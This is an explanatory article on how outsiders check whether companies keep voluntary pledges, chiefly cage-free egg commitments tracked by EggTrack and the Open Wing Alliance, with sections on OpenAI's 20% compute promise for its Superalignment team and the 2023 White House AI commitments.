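# Tracking whether companies keep voluntary pledges, from cage-free eggs to AI safety commitments

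## What a pledge must say before anyone can check it

A voluntary pledge, or commitment, is a company's public promise to do something that no law requires at the time. Food companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Commodity traders have promised not to buy crops grown on newly cleared forest. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI models have promised to test those models for dangerous abilities and publish what they find. Outsiders do most of the checking on whether companies keep these promises. A verifier is anyone who checks a company's claim against evidence, such as a campaign group, researcher, auditor, journalist or public authority. Some outside bodies also keep a tracker, a public record of what each company has promised and what it has done to keep that promise.

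Companies make these promises partly because campaigners press them to and partly because their competitors already have. When Walmart, the largest American grocer, pledged in April 2016 to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, its deadline matched the ones that Albertsons, Kroger and Supervalu had recently set (Fortune, 2016). A pledge can also cover the period before a law takes effect. The AI companies that made commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Voluntary measures also let companies try different ways of reaching a goal and use one approach across countries with different legal systems, as Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

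A company benefits from a pledge early, through praise or the end of a campaign against it, but has to carry it out later. If it does nothing, does only part of what it promised, or acts in ways that outsiders can't see, it faces no penalty. Wang and colleagues note that the promise itself can still make the company appear to be taking serious action. Outside checking partly makes up for the missing penalty by putting the company's reputation at stake again when the promise falls due.

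### Five parts

A verifier can check a pledge only if its wording settles five things:

- who makes the promise: the whole company or certain subsidiaries, and in which countries
- what it covers: which products, or which AI models
- what the company will measure, in which unit and from which starting point
- by when, and whether there are interim steps
- what evidence the company will show

Wang and colleagues ask for much the same things after trying to score companies on pledges that lacked most of them. They want each pledge to state its goal and the evidence that would count as completion, and to fit the particular companies that sign. A pledge with a part missing still has some value, but the verifier has to supply that part, and the company can reject the verifier's reading.

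### "100% cage-free eggs by 2025"

The short form of Walmart's egg pledge leaves out limits that anyone checking it would need to know. The longer form, in Walmart's *Animal Welfare* (2023), covers only Walmart U.S. and the warehouse chain Sam's Club U.S., not the company's shops abroad. The goal refers to an egg "supply chain", but the published measure counts only shell eggs, which leaves out eggs used as ingredients in other foods.

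Walmart measures the cage-free share of its net sales of shell eggs. Cage-free eggs cost more, so this overstates their share of the eggs sold. If they cost 50% more than ordinary eggs, for instance, 21% of sales would correspond to about 15% of the eggs. The percentage is based on supplier reports. Walmart requires its suppliers to follow an industry husbandry standard that includes third-party audits, but these check how farms treat hens rather than the reported percentage.

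Walmart attached conditions to its deadline. It made the goal subject to regulatory changes and based it on "available supply, affordability and customer demand", but didn't specify a price or level of demand at which a condition would count as failed. Demand also depends partly on what the retailer does. In the 2023 financial year, cage-free eggs made up 21% of shell egg sales at Walmart U.S. and 41% at Sam's Club, and the company credited the faster progress at Sam's Club to the many branches that stock cage-free eggs under its own brand. Walmart U.S. had risen from 18% two years earlier, a pace at which it would have needed another half century to reach 100%. In May 2023 the company acknowledged that it was not on track.

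Despite its escape clauses, this pledge can be checked fairly well. It has a numerical target and a date, and the company published figures on its progress, including unflattering ones.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

A number and a date are not always enough to make a pledge checkable. In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of keeping people in charge of AI systems much smarter than they are. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is computing power, chiefly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

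The pledge clearly came from OpenAI, but who was to receive the chips is much less clear. OpenAI opened its announcement by introducing the new team and the 20% in a single sentence, so the team looked like the recipient. Further down, it assigned the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI didn't give the total from which the 20% would come or define "secured", which might cover only chips already running or also capacity under contract. The four-year period ends in July 2027, and OpenAI set no yearly schedule before then and didn't promise any evidence that it had kept the pledge.

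Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to one person familiar with the team doing the work, nobody told its members whether they would get 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of it in the final year. The first reading would give the team four times as much computing power each year as the second. If OpenAI could leave most of it to the final year, no outsider could say before that year that the company had broken its promise.

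The shortfall became public through personal accounts after OpenAI disbanded the team. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the group of about 25. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later Kahn, an editor at Fortune, published the accounts of six anonymous sources. All said the team never got close to 20%, and they described OpenAI's leadership routinely refusing its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget rounds. Five said the problem worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said it dated from the team's beginnings. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests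 for comment.

The six insiders' matching accounts are good evidence that the team was short of computing power, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. None of them said what share the team received, and alignment work elsewhere in the company would count under the broader reading of the promise. They also had reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back equity that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

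The press reports led five senators to ask Altman, in a letter of 22 July (US Senate, 2024), whether OpenAI would honour the promise and how, and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. NDTV reported that OpenAI said it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, but OpenAI gave no current percentage. In a post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman similarly described the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company".

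In 2023 OpenAI had described the Superalignment team's work as an addition to its existing work to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If the new wording allows that existing work to count towards the 20%, the company could reach the figure with far less new effort, conceivably with none.

### "Empowering trust and safety teams"

In the seventh of the eight White House commitments, signatories "commit generally to empowering" trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content on a company's products. The commitment applies to every company that signed, but it contains no measure, no deadline and no requirement to produce evidence. The White House text limits some promises to models more powerful than any then on the market, but only where a commitment mentions particular models, and this one mentions none.

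Wang and colleagues had to invent a test. A company passed if it publicly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Of 16 signatories, only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, passed. They had built trust and safety assessments into their pre-launch checks and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI failed, although it had the highest score across all the commitments.

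A fail means that the researchers found no sufficient public documentation, so the result doesn't establish that 14 promises were broken. A company with a strong team would also fail if it published too little about it. Other researchers might have tested for headcount, or for the power to stop a launch, and reached a different list, and no one could tell from the wording which test was right. Wang and colleagues doubt whether commitments this general are meaningful. Ee and O'Brien had already noted in 2023, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that companies had promised to red-team their models (deliberately attack them to find flaws) without saying how the results should affect the decision to release.

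### Kinds of evidence

Even a well-worded pledge is only as checkable as the evidence behind it. The table runs from the weakest kind to the strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The company's word that it is keeping the pledge or will keep it, without figures | The company; any verifier can ask for one |
| Self-report | The company's own account of its progress, which nobody else has checked | The company; campaign groups and trackers collect these |
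| Document check | An outsider's comparison of the pledge with documents the company has released | Researchers, campaign groups, journalists |
| Audit | An examination of internal records or premises | An auditor whom the company admits, or a public authority with legal powers |
| Independent measurement | A measurement of the result itself, made without the company's help | Researchers, campaign groups, public authorities |

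Even a powerful verifier may not get strong evidence. The five senators asked OpenAI for a percentage but received a statement instead. Because they had sent a request rather than a subpoena, they were in much the same position as the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University that asked Amazon in a letter about its progress on the White House commitments.

Testimony from insiders is hard to place in this order because it is independent of the company's management and can reveal what no published document contains, but seldom comes with records that a reader could inspect. It usually reaches the public through journalists. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports because they thought companies should control their own scores through what they publish. That is fair to the companies, but such a method could not have detected the shortage of chips at OpenAI.

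The subject of a pledge also limits how high in the table a check can rank. Satellites can photograph a cleared forest, and a government can count hens. No outsider can observe how a company divides its chips among its teams, so an audit is the strongest practical check on a promise like OpenAI's. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, according to Kahn's sources, so an auditor would probably have had records to read.

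### Four questions, and four ways to retreat

People who disagree about whether a company "kept its word" are often answering different questions:

- Did the company report the pledge as kept?
- Did it keep the pledge?
- Did it do so on time?
- Did the pledge change anything?

A company's own report shows only whether the company says it met its goal. Checking whether it did requires stronger evidence, and checking whether it did so on time also requires a pledge with a deadline. A grocer that promised to be fully cage-free by 2025 and gets there in 2028 has missed its deadline, but it may still have helped hens more than a rival that met an easy target on time.

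The last question is what additional effect the pledge had, beyond what would have happened without it. Even a perfect audit cannot answer this, because it records only what happened with the pledge in place. Walmart noted in 2023 that ten American states had passed laws requiring cage-free production or sales, with compliance dates up to July 2026, so some of any rise in its cage-free figures would have come from legislation. The 16 AI companies that signed all reported what their models can do, as they had promised. Wang and colleagues observe that the market plainly rewards such reporting, and a company with a product to sell would probably have done it anyway.

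Backsliding means weakening a pledge after making it, and it takes four forms. A company can postpone the deadline but keep the promise. It can reword the pledge, changing who is bound, what is covered or what counts as success. It can withdraw the pledge entirely. Or it can stop reporting, which leaves the pledge formally in force but without new evidence of whether the company is keeping it. Withdrawal is usually the easiest to notice. A stop in reporting is harder to notice because it gives journalists no event to cover, and verifiers will only notice a missing report if they expected one.

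Readers can miss a change in a pledge's wording unless someone has kept the original. Altman presented the 2024 version of the compute promise as what the company had said the previous July, and only a reader with the 2023 post could see the difference. It is less clear whether Walmart reworded its pledge. Fortune's 2016 report quotes three conditions (supply, affordability and demand), while Walmart's 2023 page lists a fourth, regulatory changes, which Fortune may have left out. Checking this requires a dated copy of the first announcement, but companies often remove old documents from their websites, as Wang and colleagues found while gathering their evidence.

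## Cage-free eggs: how trackers count kept pledges

Walmart made its egg pledge while many other companies were making theirs. Animal advocacy groups had pressed companies about cages since the 1990s, but companies made most of their cage-free pledges from 2015 onwards, according to *Tactics In Practice*, an evidence review by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates. The campaigners went to retailers, restaurants and food manufacturers because farmers seldom rebuild their barns until buyers insist on it, and one large buyer can get many farms to change at once.

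The timing suggests that campaigns produced many of these pledges. In 2018 the charity adviser Founders Pledge found that many large companies had announced pledges right after a campaign targeted them, sometimes in joint press releases with the campaigners, and that new pledges stopped when campaigns paused. This evidence can't rule out other causes, such as new laws. Many companies accepted a deadline under campaign pressure or copied a standard one, without working out how long the change would take. More than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the world total, fell due in 2025.

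### EggTrack

The British campaign group Compassion in World Farming (2017) published the first edition of its tracker, EggTrack, in September 2017. It covered 73 companies, nearly all of them for their American pledges. Compassion chose companies that had a dated pledge, based on their revenue, the quantity of eggs they used and their influence on the market. The newest edition appeared in July 2026, alongside the press release *UK companies lead on transition to cage-free eggs* (Compassion in World Farming, 2026). That edition covers 852 pledges by 602 businesses worldwide, according to Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*. Many companies with pledges are still missing because Compassion selects only leading businesses.

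In the 2023 edition, 274 companies had 440 European pledges between them, so a company that splits its promise into parts affects the totals more than a company with a single promise.

EggTrack relies entirely on what companies report about themselves. Each year Compassion asks them to publish the cage-free percentage of their eggs before a cut-off date, which was 31 July in both 2017 and 2023. It accepts a figure only if the public can see it, on a website or in a welfare policy, an annual report or a press release. EggTrack makes these reports easier to compare than they would be separately, because Compassion asks every company the same question and records the answers together each year.

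Compassion often has to interpret those answers. In 2017 the grocer Publix reported that half of its shell egg "offerings" were cage-free, which could mean half the products on the shelf but a much smaller share of the eggs sold. Dunkin' Donuts reported 10%, but only for its breakfast sandwiches. Several grocers didn't say which eggs their figures covered, so Compassion assumed they meant only shell eggs.

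A company counts as fully cage-free only if all its eggs, including liquid egg and eggs used as ingredients, come from cage-free hens. By the newest edition, 168 of the 602 businesses had met this standard, according to British Baker. Ingredients often keep a company from meeting it. Sodexo's British and Irish catering business has reached 99% for shell eggs but only 59% for egg products such as liquid and dried egg. Only 31 of the 49 British companies in EggTrack have finished in every category, although British pledges with published figures average 97%.

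Even a reported 100% depends on how the company defines a cage, and the figure alone doesn't show whether its suppliers use "combination systems." These barns have tiers with doors and partitions that can shut hens in, either routinely or permanently. Compassion in World Farming doesn't regard them as cage-free and asks companies to rule them out in writing.

### The Open Wing Alliance's fulfilment reports

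The second main tracker belongs to the Open Wing Alliance, a network of more than 80 advocacy groups that The Humane League, an American animal charity, founded in 2016. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reports that more than 2,750 companies have made cage-free pledges. The Alliance's yearly fulfilment report covers companies of every size and classes each pledge whose deadline year has passed as kept or not kept. A company that has reached 99% cage-free is counted as not having kept its pledge, the same as a company that has done nothing.

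Advocacy groups treat a cage-free pledge as kept once the company publicly announces that all its eggs come from cage-free farms. Faunalytics lists three ways the groups confirm this: they read the company's website and reports, ask a supplier whether it sells the company cage-free eggs, or rely on a third-party audit. A supplier's confirmation is better evidence than the company's word, though the supplier has a financial interest in keeping the company as a customer. The fulfilment rate counts pledges confirmed by a supplier or auditor the same as those backed only by the company's announcement.

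Both trackers come from organisations that campaign for these pledges. They can use a high rate to show donors and other companies that pledges work, or a low rate to press the companies that are behind. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the numbers, but it has affected the headlines. In October 2025 the Alliance published *Fair and Fowl*, a separate report that ranks companies with worldwide pledges. The Humane League's press release, *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report*, announced that most global companies had reached their "2025 Cage-Free Goals". The trade press repeated the claim. Sustainable Food Business' *Majority of companies meet 2025 cage-free egg commitments, report finds* opens by saying that most companies worldwide had achieved their 2025 commitments, but the 92% figure it gives as evidence is for pledges due in 2024 or earlier.

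### How 92% and 48% can both be true

By July 2025, companies had kept 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024, according to the Alliance. A year later, Compassion counted 415 pledges with a 2025 deadline, of which companies had kept 198, or 48%. The two sets of pledges had different deadlines, so the figures would not conflict even if both organisations had used the same methods.

The due date probably explains most of the gap. Faunalytics cites February 2026 figures from Chicken Watch, a public database of chicken welfare pledges. By then companies had kept 93% of the pledges due by 2024, but only 64% of those due by 2025. The second figure includes the earlier pledges, so companies must have kept a much smaller share of the pledges due in 2025 itself. If as many pledges fell due in 2025 as in all earlier years combined, that share was 35%, because 93% and 35% average to 64%. If fewer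 fell due in 2025, the share was even lower.

That estimate is below EggTrack's 48%, although Compassion counted some months later, when more companies could have finished. The Alliance's higher figure doesn't seem to come from a more generous method, because a similar method also gives a low figure for the 2025 pledges.

Companies with early deadlines had several advantages. Companies kept more pledges in 2018 than in any other year, particularly in Europe, where an EU law had banned the barest cages since 2012. Those with early deadlines have also had more time to finish late. When the Alliance published its 2024 report, companies had kept 89% of the pledges due by 2023, and that share later rose to 93%. Many companies with 2025 deadlines had to switch to cage-free eggs in countries where few farms produced them, and some also blame bird flu and customers who wouldn't pay more.

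The effect of company size is harder to assess because neither headline figure separates large companies from small ones. EggTrack concentrates on large businesses, which have more power over suppliers and more to lose from bad publicity, but also tend to buy eggs in more forms and more countries. A small restaurant chain with one supplier can switch to cage-free eggs with a single contract.

The choice of unit matters most for worldwide pledges. According to *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release published by LiveNews.co.nz, the hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels met its cage-free commitment in 2025, compared with 0% in Greater China. A tracker that treats this as one global pledge would count it as a failure, while one that counts by region could record a near miss in America and a complete miss in Greater China. An average of the two would describe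 neither region. Percentages also aren't comparable between IHG and its competitor Marriott, because IHG measures hotels and Marriott measures spending on eggs.

Both trackers count a pledge as kept only if the company has publicly announced that all its eggs are cage-free, so a company that publishes nothing doesn't count. Pledges that companies have weakened are a bigger source of doubt. Compassion found 140 cases in which companies had postponed the deadline, removed it or withdrawn the pledge, but Footprint gives that number for all of EggTrack rather than for the 415 pledges due in 2025. If all 140 had originally been due in 2025, and Compassion had left them all out of the 415, companies would have kept only about 36% of the pledges originally due that year, though the true share is probably higher.

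### One hundred hypothetical pledges

An invented example makes the effect of these choices easier to see. Suppose that 100 companies promised to be cage-free by the end of 2025, and that a tracker counts the results in mid-2026:

- 50 companies finished on time
- 10 finished in the first half of 2026
- 15 had moved their deadline to 2030
- 10 had withdrawn the pledge
- 15 had missed the deadline without changing the pledge

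| What the tracker counts | Pledges kept | Pledges counted | Fulfilment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pledges kept on time | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Late fulfilment as well | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| The same, without withdrawn pledges | 60 | 90 | 67% |
| The same, without withdrawn or postponed pledges | 60 | 75 | 80% |

All four rates describe the same companies on the same day. Companies can also raise the last rate by withdrawing their pledges. If five of the 15 that missed the deadline now do so, the rate rises from 80% to 86% without any more hens leaving cages. A tracker can prevent this by recording each pledge when a company makes it and keeping it in the denominator even if the company later withdraws it.

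Weighting companies by the eggs they buy changes the rate again. Suppose that 20 of the 100 companies are large and buy 4% of the eggs each, while the other 80 buy 0.25% each. If only eight of the large companies are among the 60 that finished, those eight account for 32% of the eggs and the 52 small ones for 13%, so the rate falls from 60% to 45%. If 16 of the large companies are among the 60, the rate rises to 75%.

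Weighting this way still leaves out partial progress. If the 40 companies that hadn't finished were buying half their eggs cage-free, then in the first case 72.5% of all the eggs would be cage-free, even though the companies that had kept their pledges would account for only 45% of them. In EggTrack's actual data, 29% of the pledges that missed their 2025 deadline had reached at least 75% cage-free.

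When Carley Betts announced the Alliance's 92% figure on an online forum, a reader asked what it would be if companies were weighted by their number of hens or eggs, because 92% would overstate progress if the bigger buyers had kept fewer of their pledges. The objection is sound, and it also applies to EggTrack's 48%. But it's hard to act on, because companies that publish a cage-free percentage often don't publish how many eggs it refers to. A tracker would have to estimate the quantities from sales or the number of restaurants.

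The same reader pointed out that the Alliance had stopped counting in different months. It took the 89% in its 2024 report from data up to April 2024, and the 92% from data up to July 2025. Companies that had missed their deadlines therefore had three more months to finish before the second count. The reader suggested counting at the end of each deadline year, which would also show how many companies had finished on time.

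Betts replied that the Alliance normally publishes in May with data up to April, but in 2025 its staff had prioritized a large investigation of egg farms and didn't want to discard the extra months of data. Betts added that the rate would have risen even with an April cut-off. That settles doubts about the direction of the change, but not about its size or how many pledges companies kept on time. Sarfas writes that the vast majority of companies with 2024 deadlines met them, but the rate can't establish that because it also covers every earlier deadline and includes seven months of 2025.

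### Why the 85% average leaves out silent companies

Compassion also reports in the newest EggTrack that the "average cage-free transition" is 85%, up from 75% in 2023. This is much higher than the 48% partly because an average gives credit for partial progress. A company that is 80% cage-free counts as 80% in the average but does not count as having kept its pledge. The other reason is that Compassion can only average the percentages that companies publish.

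The regional results show that the 2023 average doesn't cover all 715 commitments, although Compassion's description of it as an average "across 715 commitments worldwide" suggests that it does.

| Region, EggTrack 2023 | Pledges | Share with a published figure | Average among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 88 | 56% | 64% |
| Europe | 440 | 75% | 80% |
| United States | 147 | 74% | 73% |
| Asia-Pacific | 40 | 60% | 57% |

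By these shares, companies had published figures for about 512 of the 715 pledges. The average for those 512 was about 76%, close to the published 75%. If the companies that hadn't reported had bought no cage-free eggs, the average for all 715 would have been about 54%. If they had all fully met their pledges, it would have been about 83%. The true average lay between these two figures and was probably below 75%, because companies with good figures have more reason to publish them.

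Even less data was available in earlier years. Compassion in World Farming (2019) found published figures for only 26% of the pledges due in 2025, and those figures averaged 52%. The average for the whole group could have been anywhere from 14% to 88%, depending on the companies that didn't report. In a chart of leading retailers, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds cage-free campaigns, entered 0% for any that didn't report, an assumption it calls conservative. This gives the lowest possible average and prevents a company from raising the average by not reporting.

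The rise from 75% to 85% also partly reflects a change in the sample, which grew from 715 pledges to 852. This kind of average can rise because companies bought more cage-free eggs, because companies that had already met their pledges joined the list, or because companies with poor figures stopped publishing them. Comparing the same companies in both years rules out the second cause, but only a steady rate of reporting rules out the third. In 2023, Compassion made a same-company comparison for worldwide pledges and found an increase of 6.9%.

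### What silence shows

In EggTrack's first years, most of the American companies it covered published nothing. Twenty of 73 had reported in 2017 and 27 of 100 in 2018, or 27% in both years, before the share rose to 40% in 2019, according to Compassion in World Farming (2019). Reporting was more common in Europe. Of the 83 companies in Compassion's first European edition, in 2018, 75% had published a figure for at least part of their supply, but only 43% had done so for all of it.

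European companies had more good news to report than American ones, so the difference in reporting doesn't necessarily mean they were more honest. By 2018, 76 European pledges had fallen due, and companies had reported meeting 74 of them. Most American companies had deadlines several years away, and American egg farms were converting more slowly than the pledges required. Compassion found in 2019 that companies were more likely to publish figures as their deadlines approached, and that those with the nearest deadlines had made the most progress.

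If a company reports nothing long before its deadline, that is weak evidence that it will break its pledge. Compassion's 2017 list of companies that had disclosed nothing includes Kraft Heinz and Conagra, two large American food manufacturers with 2025 deadlines. Kraft Heinz reached its American goal by 2023, and Conagra met its goal a year early.

Silence after a deadline is stronger evidence of a missed pledge, since a company that has met its pledge can end the pressure by saying so on its website. Three companies on the 2017 list, Disney, Marriott and the caterer Delaware North, had deadlines of 2015 or 2016 and had published nothing to show they had met them.

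Disney and Hilton gave Compassion no percentage, but both answered when Bloomberg asked food companies about their egg pledges. McDonald's answered too, but only to repeat that its deadline was 2025. Companies may find a reporter easier to answer because they can give a general assurance, while Compassion wants an exact share for the whole supply chain. They may also answer because the reporter is about to publish a story whether they reply or not.

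Hilton's case shows how the missing percentage can hide a shortfall. The company had promised to be cage-free by 2017 and had done so in some of the 19 countries its pledges covered, but it refused to tell campaigners where it had fallen short or why. The Humane League launched a public campaign against Hilton in May 2019, and less than a day later the company adopted a new worldwide policy.

Some companies publicly acknowledge missing a deadline. Puratos, a supplier of bakery ingredients, had promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by the end of 2025. In May 2026 it acknowledged on its website that progress had been slower than expected, and its cage-free share was 35%, according to British Baker.

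Companies often don't report progress on the Better Chicken Commitment, a harder pledge that covers chickens raised for meat. It has five requirements, including slower-growing breeds, which cost farmers more. By February 2026, companies had kept only 6% of these pledges due by 2025, and 76% of the companies with such a deadline had published no progress. Some of those companies may have met four of the five requirements, but the public record doesn't distinguish them from companies that met none.

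In a 2024 review of European companies, Compassion used the label "Laggards" both for companies that weren't reporting and for those whose figures had got worse. The label puts pressure on companies to report, which is part of EggTrack's purpose. But it also loses information, because a company that reports a fall from 60% to 50% cage-free has at least let outsiders see the decline.

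## Cage-free eggs: postponed and withdrawn pledges, and what hen counts show

By mid-2026, companies had weakened or withdrawn about one in six of the 852 pledges in EggTrack. Footprint reports that companies had postponed 61, removed the deadline from 29 and withdrawn 50, including those of the grocer Spar and the restaurant chain Prezzo in Britain and Ireland. Only 21 of the postponed pledges had a new timetable for full compliance. The other 40, plus the 29 with no deadline, make 69 pledges that are formally in force but have no published timetable, more than the number withdrawn.

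Outsiders can easily spot a postponement because the original pledge had a fixed date, after which anyone can ask whether the company finished. They can spot a deleted deadline or a pledge that has disappeared only if someone kept the original, and a stop in reporting only if someone regularly asks for figures. But Footprint describes the 2026 EggTrack as the first since 2023, so Compassion in World Farming published no new edition in the two years before most pledges were due.

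In the Open Philanthropy newsletter *Crunch time for cage-free*, Bollard and Buckland (2025) note that Albertsons and Marriott still published their progress but had quietly removed their pledges to reach 100% cage-free. Subway and Best Western still promised to finish by the end of 2025 but hadn't shared any figures in years. A tracker would have to record both policies and percentages to catch all four cases.

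### How companies retreated

An early case involves chickens raised for meat. In 2010 the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's promised to raise welfare standards for all its own-brand fresh chicken within five years. It publicised the promise widely and received an award from Compassion. Eight years later, less than 20% of the chicken it sold met the higher standard, and the company abandoned the promise, according to Šimčikas's 2019 essay for the research group Rethink Priorities, *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments*. Šimčikas doesn't report a reason from the company. Campaigners criticised Sainsbury's publicly, but the campaign died down without winning a new promise.

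In 2007 Smithfield Foods, the world's largest pork producer, announced that over the next ten years it would phase out gestation stalls, the narrow crates that hold pregnant sows, on the farms it owned. It delayed the plan in 2009, blaming the recession. The Humane Society of the United States responded with an undercover investigation and complaints about false advertising, and in 2011 Smithfield recommitted to 2017. In January 2018 the company announced that it had kept the pledge, and it still says so. But it continued to keep sows in what it now called "individual stalls" for the first five to six weeks of pregnancy, roughly a third of its length.

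Šimčikas acknowledges that the term "gestation stall" was already somewhat ambiguous, and that Smithfield itself may have introduced the ambiguity. Even so, the 2007 announcement contained no exception for early pregnancy. A definition in the original pledge, such as "any stall in which a pregnant sow cannot turn around", would have prevented the ambiguity.

In 2019 the hotel group Radisson pledged to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. By autumn 2025 it was reporting low levels of fulfilment and had removed the deadline, according to Burrows in *Cracking progress on cage-free eggs while others fall fowl of commitments*. Radisson explained in an April 2026 status report, quoted by LiveNews.co.nz, that it would concentrate on putting the policy into practice and wouldn't set "additional time-bound public targets" where it saw no credible way of meeting them. Giving reasons is more candid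 than silence, but outsiders now have no date on which to judge the company.

Other companies have kept their pledges only for the markets where they had already succeeded. Unilever promised in 2018 to go cage-free worldwide and reached 100% in Europe and North America, but only 7% in Asia and Oceania by 2023, the latest year for which it gives a figure for that region. According to Compassion in World Farming, it then dropped the global goal when 68% of its eggs were cage-free. Kraft Heinz also had a worldwide pledge for 2025, but in its September 2026 policy it promises to use only cage-free eggs in North America and Europe and to "monitor" availability and affordability elsewhere. A year earlier, the Open Wing Alliance had commended Kraft Heinz and other manufacturers for their progress or plans. Sodexo kept its worldwide goal but moved the date to as late as 2035 for countries where few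 farms produce cage-free eggs.

### Demand, price and supply

American retailers and caterers mostly cited market conditions for postponing or withdrawing their pledges. Walmart said that neither its customers nor its suppliers had kept pace with its aspiration. Kroger cited slow growth in the cage-free share of its egg sales, Target cited the higher price of cage-free eggs, and the food distributor US Foods cited bird flu.

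Bollard and Buckland reject all three explanations, though they write for a funder of the campaigns, so they are not neutral. They argue that Kroger's promise to stop selling caged eggs didn't depend on which eggs shoppers chose when both kinds were on the shelf. Costco and Trader Joe's had stopped selling caged eggs, and so had Kroger in the states that required it. The argument is weaker against Walmart, whose pledge named customer demand as a condition.

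Bollard and Buckland have stronger evidence on price. At a Target in Chicago in June 2025, the cheapest dozen cage-free eggs cost $4.69, which was $1.70 more than the cheapest caged eggs. Producing them cost farmers only 19 cents more. In Michigan, where the law bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold a dozen cage-free eggs for $2.99, the same price as the cheapest caged eggs in Chicago. Bollard and Buckland found the same pattern at every other supermarket chain they checked. They infer that retailers charge more for cage-free eggs because some shoppers will pay it, and stop when no cheaper eggs are on sale beside them.

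Official figures also suggest that the price gap depends heavily on what retailers decide to charge. In the third week of March 2026, American supermarkets advertised cage-free eggs at an average of $1.41 a dozen more than caged ones, according to the US Department of Agriculture's weekly *Egg Markets Overview* (2026). A week later, during Easter promotions, the difference was 52 cents, a drop too fast to be explained by changes in the cost of keeping hens.

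Bird flu did disrupt the egg market severely. American farms lost 151.2 million egg-laying birds to it between February 2022 and April 2026, according to The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026). But the disease reduced the supply of caged eggs more than cage-free eggs, and Bollard and Buckland point out that US Foods had made little progress before it arrived. By April 2026 a dozen eggs cost $2.25 on average, 62% less than a year earlier. The virus has since returned, and in November the large producer Cal-Maine began culling about 1.76 million birds in Florida. Even so, the industry still had too many eggs, according to Zimmerman's *Cal-Maine halts egg production at Florida plant after bird flu outbreak* (2026).

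Cheap caged eggs create a different problem for the pledges by drawing shoppers away from cage-free eggs. After the 2015 bird flu outbreak, caged eggs became so expensive that many shoppers bought cage-free ones instead. Retailers were making their pledges at the same time, and Šimčikas suggests that the temporarily smaller price difference may have helped campaigners win those pledges. Once prices fell, the shoppers went back to caged eggs, and farmers with unsold cage-free eggs scaled back their plans to convert. Shoppers could switch back again now that prices have fallen in 2026, at least where retailers still stock both kinds.

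### Egg credits

A company that can't find cage-free eggs in one country can pay for them elsewhere through an egg credit scheme. For example, a hotel that uses a million caged eggs a year pays a farmer elsewhere the extra cost of producing a million cage-free eggs. The farmer sells those eggs on the ordinary market, and the hotel claims the credit. Bollard and Buckland call these schemes "cage-free impact incentives" and mention them as an option for countries where supply isn't yet reliable.

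Credits don't fulfil a pledge to buy or serve only cage-free eggs, because the hotel's kitchen still uses eggs from caged hens, but they would fulfil a pledge that allowed them from the start. A company that starts allowing credits after falling short has changed its pledge, even if the new version does as much for hens.

The new version does as much only if the payment moves hens out of cages they would otherwise have stayed in, as when a farmer builds a barn because of it. The payment changes nothing if the farmer already had the barn and a buyer for the eggs. The same egg can also count twice, once for the hotel that bought the credit and once for the supermarket that sells the egg as cage-free. A tracker could deal with most of this by listing credits separately, for example by showing a company as 60% cage-free with credits for the other 40%. Readers could then decide how much the credits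 were worth.

### What campaigners do after a missed date

Few people who studied the pledges expected every company to keep them. Founders Pledge estimated a 60% chance that companies would follow through on cage-free pledges, and another charity evaluator, Animal Charity Evaluators, used an average of about 53% for all welfare pledges. Both figures were judgements, and they were not far from Compassion's count, which found that companies had kept 48% of pledges due in 2025 by mid-2026. Some late companies will still finish.

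Campaigners have been trying to raise that share by publicising failures. The Humane League is publishing *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) as separate reports on caterers, food manufacturers and restaurants. The manufacturers' edition has a "Hall of Fame" with companies such as Hershey, which went fully cage-free in 2022, and a "Hall of Shame" that gives a specific charge against each company. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) relays the charges that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had removed their policies, stopped reporting and missed the 2025 deadline. It also relays the charge that the frozen-food maker Ruiz Foods had missed the deadline and had a policy whose scope was unclear.

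Advocacy groups use these lists in their campaigns. On the web page *These Household Brands Broke Their Word* (2026), The Humane League names familiar products, such as Tastykake cakes, and lets shoppers message the companies' executives. Another group, Animal Equality, questioned Kroger's chief executive, Greg Foran, on camera. The page *Greg Foran* (2026) shows the video and provides an email asking for a meeting. In October 2026 more than fifty campaigners gathered in Bangkok to press ten international companies over their pledges in Asia.

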